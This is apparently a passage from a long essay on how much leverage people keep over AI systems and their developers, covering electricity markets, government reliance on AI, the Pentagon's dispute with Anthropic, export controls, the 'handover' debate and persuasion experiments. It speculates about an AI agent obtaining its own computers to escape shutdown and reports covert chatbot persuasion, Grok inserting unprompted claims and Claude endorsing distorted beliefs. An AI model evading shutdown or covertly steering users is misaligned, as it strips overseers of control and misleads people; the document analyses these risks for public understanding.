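Open models also take some leverage away from people. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company can close a criminal's account, but it can't recall a model that the criminal has downloaded. An AI agent's developer would likewise be unable to cut it off if it had obtained its own computers and a copy of an open model to run on them. Only the owners of the hardware and the power supply could still shut it down.

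## Energy and land: whether AI could outbid people

The owners of power stations can shut down an AI system even when its developer can't. But people need electricity too. An AI company can buy more AI chips without depriving many households of anything they wanted, but buying more electricity may raise the price of heating and cooking. These purchases are lawful, and the sellers welcome them.

Mohseni lists being outbid for energy as one way that people's disagreement point, meaning what they would have without a deal, can fall without a fight. Suppose a town could produce 40 units a year without AI and spends 5 of them on energy. If AI companies' bids triple the price, the same energy costs 15 units, which lowers the town's disagreement point by 10. If the gains from cooperation are split equally, the town then gets 5 units less from any deal with those companies. Whoever sells the energy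 gains from the higher price, but people as a whole lose when AI uses energy they would otherwise have used.

### Smith's exception

Smith's case for well-paid human jobs depends on computing power staying scarce, and he makes an exception if companies can always turn more energy into more computing. It might then be profitable to starve people to run more AI. The owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

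Markets have let richer buyers far away outbid local people before. Smith mentions that farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households in the area short. In India in the late nineteenth century, farmland was used for cash crops, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

Smith doubts that AI will go this far, partly because he expects most governments to limit or tax its use of energy if lives are at stake. He also argues that energy isn't what makes computing scarce. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little over time. The current shortage of memory chips supports this argument. But if chips became cheap and plentiful, companies would have reason to keep buying them until electricity became the limit.

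### What each side could pay for a kilowatt-hour

PJM operates the largest regional power grid in the United States and serves 13 states. Data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). That implies a total of about $116 per megawatt-hour, or 11.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, before local delivery costs.

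An advanced AI data centre can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the chips. Spread over five years of constant use, $40,000 comes to 91 cents per kilowatt-hour, about eight times the price of the electricity. If electricity doubled in price, the combined cost of equipment and power would rise by only about 11%.

Now suppose customers pay $1.50 for the computing that one kilowatt-hour runs. The operator could pay up to 59 cents for the electricity and still recover the cost of the equipment. Once it has bought the equipment, it is better off running it than leaving it idle whenever electricity costs less than $1.50 per kilowatt-hour. The table compares the operator with a household with an income of $50,000 that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

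| Price per kilowatt-hour | Household's yearly cost | Share of its income | What the data centre's operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6 cents | $1,160 | 2% | Runs it and has reason to build more |
| 59 cents | $5,900 | 12% | Runs it, but gains nothing by building more |
| $1.50 | $15,000 | 30% | Is about to switch it off |

The household would probably pay more than $1.50 for the few kilowatt-hours that run its lights and refrigerator. It would give up much of its heating and air conditioning long before the price got that high, and a poorer household would give them up sooner. So an AI company could outbid people for much of their electricity without outbidding them for all of it.

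New supply costs far less than 59 cents, so prices would stay that high only if AI's demand for electricity grew faster than anyone could build power stations to meet it.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts at 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would be roughly 3% of the world's electricity and slightly more than Japan uses today. Consumption by data centres built for AI grew by 50% in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but newer uses, such as agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

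In the projection, data centres' electricity use grows by about 14% a year. If that rate continued after 2030 and all other use grew by 3% a year, data centres would use a quarter of the world's electricity by the early 2050s. If their use grew by 50% a year instead, they would reach that share in about 2036. The IEA thinks shortages of chips and electrical equipment make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but that growth could be faster after 2030.

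Land is much less of a constraint. Solar farms that produced all 950 terawatt-hours would cover roughly 12,000 square kilometres, about the area of Qatar and less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. Companies compete with people for sites near power lines and water long before they compete for land in general.

The same is true of electricity. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American demand up to 2030, and they cluster in a few regions.

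### What households already pay

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt per day was $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. It reached $325 in the latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), a report for the state of New Jersey.

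Data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four, according to PJM's independent market monitor, as BTW Media reports. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers may therefore pay to keep power stations available for data centres that never open.

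Utilities pass the costs on to customers in amounts that vary by state and company. If they passed on the $10.48 evenly, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105. That figure excludes any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of new power lines. War in the Middle East has also raised the cost of generation in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Where a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can lower prices by paying part of the fixed costs.

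Prices in the last three auctions would have been higher without a cap, which PJM (2026) set in coordination with the 13 governors and the federal energy regulator. The cap limits how far data centres can drive up households' bills, but it doesn't add to the electricity supply. PJM's reserves were about 210 megawatts below target in the auction for 2026–27 and about 6,520 megawatts below in the next, as Utility Dive reports, and they fell short again in July 2026. If the shortage gets bad enough, someone will have to decide who goes without electricity.

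### On-site power and long contracts

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired generators at the data centre. The IEA estimates that such generators may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building by early 2026. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so a 100-megawatt data centre needs 130 to 170 megawatts of generation. Gas turbines are also scarce, so building on site may not be any faster, and developers still prefer the grid for most data centres.

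A company that generates its own power no longer needs the grid operator's consent, but it still needs environmental permits, pipeline gas and people to service the turbines. The leverage therefore passes to regulators, gas suppliers and technicians. New York's recent restrictions apply to sites that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts, which does not seem to exempt sites with their own generators.

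Long-term power contracts still leave the grid operator with some leverage. A data centre's owner might agree to buy a wind farm's output for 15 years at a fixed price, but the electricity normally still travels over the public grid. The grid operator can refuse to connect the site, or cut it off in an emergency. The contract mainly protects the buyer from rising prices, and if it doesn't pay for any new supply, other customers bear more of any shortage.

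PJM's market monitor wants to use such contracts to protect households. Under its proposal, new data centres would either bring their own generation or get their power through a separate purchase on 15-year contracts. Both options would keep costs off other people's bills, but they affect bargaining differently. A data centre with its own power station is harder to switch off, which raises what Mohseni calls the AI's independence. New power stations on the public grid could protect households about as well while leaving the grid operator in control of the connection. Texas partly preserved that control in June 2025 with a law that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

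### Where people have refused or set terms

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they had requested, even if they used less. The requirement lasts for up to 12 years. After the order, requests for connections fell by more than half, which suggests that many had been speculative.

Tucson, Arizona, had less success with an outright refusal. In August 2025 its city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a planned data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer changed the design to use much less water and continued the project outside the city limits, and in December state regulators approved its electricity supply.

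New York went further on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium. For a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials write rules for them. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that the pause also covers expansions whose permit applications were incomplete. New York had fairly little to lose by refusing, because it had almost no large data centres, as Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*.

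Other legislators want permanent rules. By early December, a stricter New York bill was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that negotiations over similar regulation stalled in Illinois. The US House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed a bill that would have required state regulators to consider, but not to impose, a charge on large electricity users for the grid costs they cause. The Senate blocked it on 30 September, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*.

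Communities and regulators still have leverage, and some have used it over costs of around $100 a household. This supports Smith's expectation that governments would step in well before anyone starved. But most of that leverage is local. In late 2025 at least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres, so a company that one state turns away can often find another that will offer it a tax break. Mohseni predicts this kind of undercutting among interchangeable suppliers. Despite campaigns against data centres, developers planned to start $160 billion worth of them in America in the last quarter of 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

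Most of the refusals also concern unbuilt sites. Switching off a data centre that hospitals and banks already use would harm people far more than turning down a proposal. Many opponents mainly object to higher bills, water use or noise. A company could satisfy them by paying for its own power and cooling, and they would then have little reason to ask who controls the AI inside.

### What happened to the horses

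The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that AI would not make human labour worthless. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) recounts that one of the most common replies was to ask about horses. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something even after engines improved. Yet *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960.

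Suppose a horse's work was worth $300 a year and its keep cost $200. Once tractors reduced the value of that work to $150, the owner lost $50 a year by keeping the horse, even though pulling was still what it did best. Smith notes that horse feed became cheaper. City land for stables and people's time to care for the animals were the scarce resources, and both were worth more in other uses. Horses are good evidence that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living, and that a rival use can take away the resources they need without harming them directly.

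The economist John Horton thinks it is misleading to compare low-skilled workers to horses. Horses did a single job, exerting force, so a machine that did it better could replace them almost entirely. Horton points out that most low-skilled jobs now require a mix of abilities. His argument is good for machines like tractors but weaker for AI, which already does many kinds of work, though robots still lag behind people at physical tasks.

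The analogy fails more seriously on power. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many to breed, keep or slaughter. People own homes, land and shares in power companies. They can also refuse permits for data centres, and vote for a government that limits what data centres use or pays people an income when their work is worth little. Growth would make such policies easier to afford, although Mohseni cautions that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. The history of horses is a fair warning about wages, but a much weaker guide to what happens to people who still have these powers.

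## Government: what is handed over and what can be taken back

Permits, taxes and votes protect people only if their government can form its own judgement and enforce it. A government can license an AI company, fine it or shut it down. But governments also buy AI from these companies and increasingly use it to govern. Their leverage over the companies depends on what they would lose by giving up AI, and on what they can still make its developers do.

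### Officials who draft and decide with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. Staff heard that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel told them he wanted rules that were good enough, not perfect, and that a first draft should take about 20 minutes. Officials still have to approve each rule and answer public comments, and a court can strike down a badly reasoned one. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch a bad draft.

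ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used AI to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The AI analyzed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 of them and valued over a thousand at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. People were supposed to check the list, and the department later cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. Officials made the final decisions, but the AI had selected which contracts to consider cancelling.

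Most official use is more routine. Britain gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. A government could give that up without much difficulty. But use is growing quickly. At 11 American agencies reviewed by Congress's audit office, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

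### A few suppliers

In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency agreed to buy ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price, and Google charged 47 cents. Taxpayers got an excellent deal for the first year, but the companies presumably expected to earn the money back later, once officials had built their work around the products and switching would be expensive.

The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a month earlier. A buyer with four competing suppliers is in a fairly strong position, as long as it can move its work between them. Government demand is strong even amid political disputes. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a court had blocked the White House's attempt to ban Anthropic's products, federal agencies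 were eager for new AI tools and were waiting for guidance on whether they could use Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies also try to influence who governs and which laws pass. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million the year before. Meta, which has many other interests, spent about $26 million.

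The sums for elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes AI laws that vary from state to state. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

American federal campaigns cost around $15 billion in 2024, so $125 million is less than 1% of the total. But spread over 50 contests, it would come to $2.5 million each, roughly what a winning campaign for the House of Representatives spends. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI bill may decide not to sponsor the next one. The split between the two groups limits this effect, since a candidate whom one group attacks may get help from the other, but it won't protect candidates on questions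 where the companies agree.

For now, this spending on lobbying adds to the power of the people who own and run the companies. It would add to the power of AI systems only if those people stopped deciding what to lobby for.

### Why reliance is hard to reverse

Suppose a benefits office has 200 officers who each decide 5 claims a day, or 1,000 in all. It then brings in an AI system that decides claims in seconds. Applying becomes easier, partly because people use AI to fill in the forms, and claims rise to 5,000 a day. The office keeps 20 officers, who can each check 25 of the system's decisions a day. Together they check 500, or 10%, and the rest go out unchecked.

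Suppose a court then finds that the system is unfair and considers ordering the office to stop using it. The 20 officers could decide 100 claims a day by hand, so the backlog would grow by 4,900 every working day. Even if the office rehired all 180 people who left, it would still fall 4,000 claims short each day, because the number of claims has grown to match what the system can handle. The judge may well let the system run while its developer fixes it. The court still has the legal power to stop the system, but using that power would now seriously harm the claimants it wants to protect.

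The office could limit this cost by keeping more officers than it needs and having them decide some claims from scratch. The extra officers would look wasteful in any year when nothing went wrong, so a finance ministry would probably cut them.

Rivals make it even harder to take back decisions handed to AI, most clearly in defence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in February 2026 that such weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (interview quoted in Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). A general who believes this can't safely return decisions to people unless the other side does so too.

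### The Pentagon changes supplier

The Pentagon took work away from one AI system in 2026. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these details from the later court opinion.

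Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because it had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company more widely for refusing its terms, for instance by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power. That decision supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk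 designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026).

Anthropic refused to permit some uses of Claude, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. By June, it was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic therefore lost a customer, and its refusal probably did not prevent the uses it objected to, unless the other suppliers set similar limits. An AI supplier can refuse an improper order, as soldiers can, but a government that used to need thousands of willing soldiers now needs only one willing supplier.

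The 180 days for the switch ran out on 2 September, but the Pentagon had only just stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, because Claude was built into several systems. These included Maven, a data platform run by Palantir, in which Claude sorted and analysed intelligence. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays these details from the BBC. A month's delay is modest for a department of that size, and the switch suggests that a determined buyer with good alternatives can replace a deeply embedded AI supplier in about seven months. It is much weaker evidence on whether the Pentagon could do without AI, since other companies' models replaced Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also describes the early deployment of frontier models tuned for military use.

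### Two models withdrawn and one held back

The government showed in June that it could also take an AI model away from the public. On 2 June President Trump signed an order telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that used export controls to bar every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

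The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it did that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

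Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request from two White House offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that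 this should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI had a clear financial reason to agree. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $50 million, while a forced withdrawal like Anthropic's would cost $500 million. The company is better off accepting the delay if it thinks refusing has more than a 10% chance of leading to a withdrawal. Before 12 June, it might have put that chance near zero.

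| State action | What happened | How long it took or lasted | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon orders Claude's removal | The Pentagon switched suppliers | About 7 months | OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both models the same day | 18 days | Anthropic's older models and its rivals' |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited access to about 20 partners | 12 days | GPT-5.5 and rival models |

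These cases are strong evidence that a state can still coerce the companies that make AI. One letter led to the removal of two of the world's most capable models within hours. But coercion caused little disruption each time, because users could switch to a model nearly as good. A harder test would be withdrawing every advanced model for three months. Hospitals, banks and the government's own departments would object, and the government might back down.

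The orders also worked because Anthropic and OpenAI have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. An AI system that ran on its own computers, without an owner, would have none of these, so a government would have to find the machines and cut off their electricity. In Mohseni's terms, the government penalised companies whose AI has very little independence, so we can't infer from the episode whether it could coerce an AI that had a lot.

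California's lawsuit against OpenAI has the same limit. The state sued on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, AI companies will have a stronger reason to restrain their agents. But the suit holds an owner responsible for what its AI did, so it works only if a court can reach the owner and the owner can pay.

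### Power over AI without much oversight

The June episode may reassure people who fear that AI will escape human control, but perhaps not those who fear that a few officials will control it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls effectively turned a voluntary framework into compulsory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to the best models and deny it to the other's. The center, a critic of the administration, has no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a power that nobody outside the White House can inspect.

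The law offers some protection. Before the export controls, Just Security could fairly argue that the president needed a statute to impose compulsory licensing and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without one. But the Commerce Department used an existing export law, and getting its models back mattered more to Anthropic than a ruling. Companies that depend on official goodwill often settle, which leaves the limits of the government's power untested. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

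The government's leverage over AI companies grew in 2026, but voters, Congress and the courts gained little say over how it was used. That matters because leaders could use AI to entrench themselves. The think tank wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. This would keep most of the government's leverage and make it harder to abuse.

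### Should people ever hand over decisions?

In late November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should give decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. They think refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can clearly prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, just as people should drive much less if driverless cars are safer.

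Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

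Executives at other companies took the opposite position, mostly without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had given a lecture in October against what he called the industry's silent consensus that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He did not accuse his peers of wanting AI to take over.

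Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei would slow or stop some automation, for example where it threatens severe job losses or where AI builds its successors without enough human supervision.

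Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its original report.

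Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he does, and says other leaders at Anthropic express support more openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. But he also argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover if it builds superintelligence, and that the only stable alternative is not to build it. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has proposed using trusted AI systems to monitor and contain untrustworthy ones. That would still require limiting the pace of progress, and by Mowshowitz's account Barak doesn't know a good way to do so.

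On paper, the two sides hardly differ. Both reject rule by AI, and both sell products that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task makes sense for a car, but it is much less helpful for a government because so much of governing consists of tasks, such as drafting a pipeline rule, deciding a benefits claim or sorting intelligence. AI could end up doing all of these without anyone formally handing over the government.

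A more useful test for each task is whether people could take it back, how long that would take and who would suffer meanwhile. By that test, driving and deciding benefits claims could be more alike than they look, since a country that stopped training drivers would also struggle to return to human driving. None of the executives has said publicly which tasks would fail the test, or what their company would do to keep them reversible.

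## Knowledge and persuasion: whether people could judge what is happening

A government will take a task back from AI only if it can tell that the AI is doing the task badly. It also has to know what threats it can make before it can use them. Officials who control permits, courts and the power supply could fail to use that control because they had misjudged their position.

In the earlier division of 100 units, people who could produce 40 alone got 60. Suppose their advisers, who rely on the AI system's forecasts, convince them that they could produce only 10 alone. They then accept an offer of 45 as fair and lose 15 units, as much as if their fallback had really dropped to 10. The opposite mistake can be worse, because people who could produce only 10 but believe they could still produce 40 might reject a fair offer of 45 and end up with 10.

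*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) defines epistemic power as control over what counts as fact. It distinguishes this from narrative power, which shapes how people interpret the facts, and from economic, physical and legal or institutional power. It calls epistemic power "upstream" of other kinds because it strengthens them. For example, whoever holds the market data can trade better, and whoever selects the evidence for a new law can influence the law's content. The paper also treats some AI systems as actors in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. The argument about epistemic power doesn't depend on this, since a company that controlled such a system would have the same advantage.

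Two British cases suggest when people can correct an AI system. In 2020 an algorithm lowered the exam grades of many students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to go back to teachers' assessments. A fraud-detection system at the welfare department flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no good way to contest the result because the staff relied on the same system. Having their teachers' assessments to compare with the algorithm's grades probably helped the students win.

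An AI system or its owner could gain epistemic dominance (control over what others can know and check) by persuading people, by becoming an adviser they follow out of habit, or by doing work that nobody else can check. In the last case, it would hardly matter whether people trusted the system or its owner.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

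The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they changed opinion | AI's lead in points |
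|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

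Those claims could persuade without being true, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. This is more worrying than the AI's lead over the debaters, because people who can't recognise a false claim have no reason to look for a correction.

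The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded.

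The researchers told the systems what to argue, so these results are better evidence about the power of AI's owners than about AI acting for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the best models, because developers decide which positions their models will argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models beat standard campaign advertisements but differed in skill, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

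### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

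Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question index, the covert effect was barely detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But those who did hear the argument shifted their views only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

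Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the persuader, because users rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Cruder attempts are even easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon covered it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect a subtler campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in the answers.

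A determined company might make a more persuasive chatbot than this one by training the model to persuade, instead of merely instructing it, or by slanting the sources it uses. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they would expect even smaller effects in a heated election. Their experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction could not easily swing a country's opinions.

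Officials may be more exposed to AI persuasion than most people, who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. But an official who drafts a regulation with AI may discuss policy with it for hours, and long, detailed exchanges like these changed minds in the experiments. Neither team tested officials, who might resist because they know their subject. In the British experiments, though, knowledge helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

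### What 1.5 million conversations show about reliance

People may also give up their own judgement without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In one study, AI models rated each conversation with Claude for its potential to distort what the user believed, how they judged right and wrong, or what they did. In severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them, or told users to leave partners it called abusive. Some users asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance and apparently sent its messages unchanged.

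| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

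Conversations with severe potential for distortion are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would still be about 76,000. They may also be hard to discourage, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Among conversations that users had rated, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

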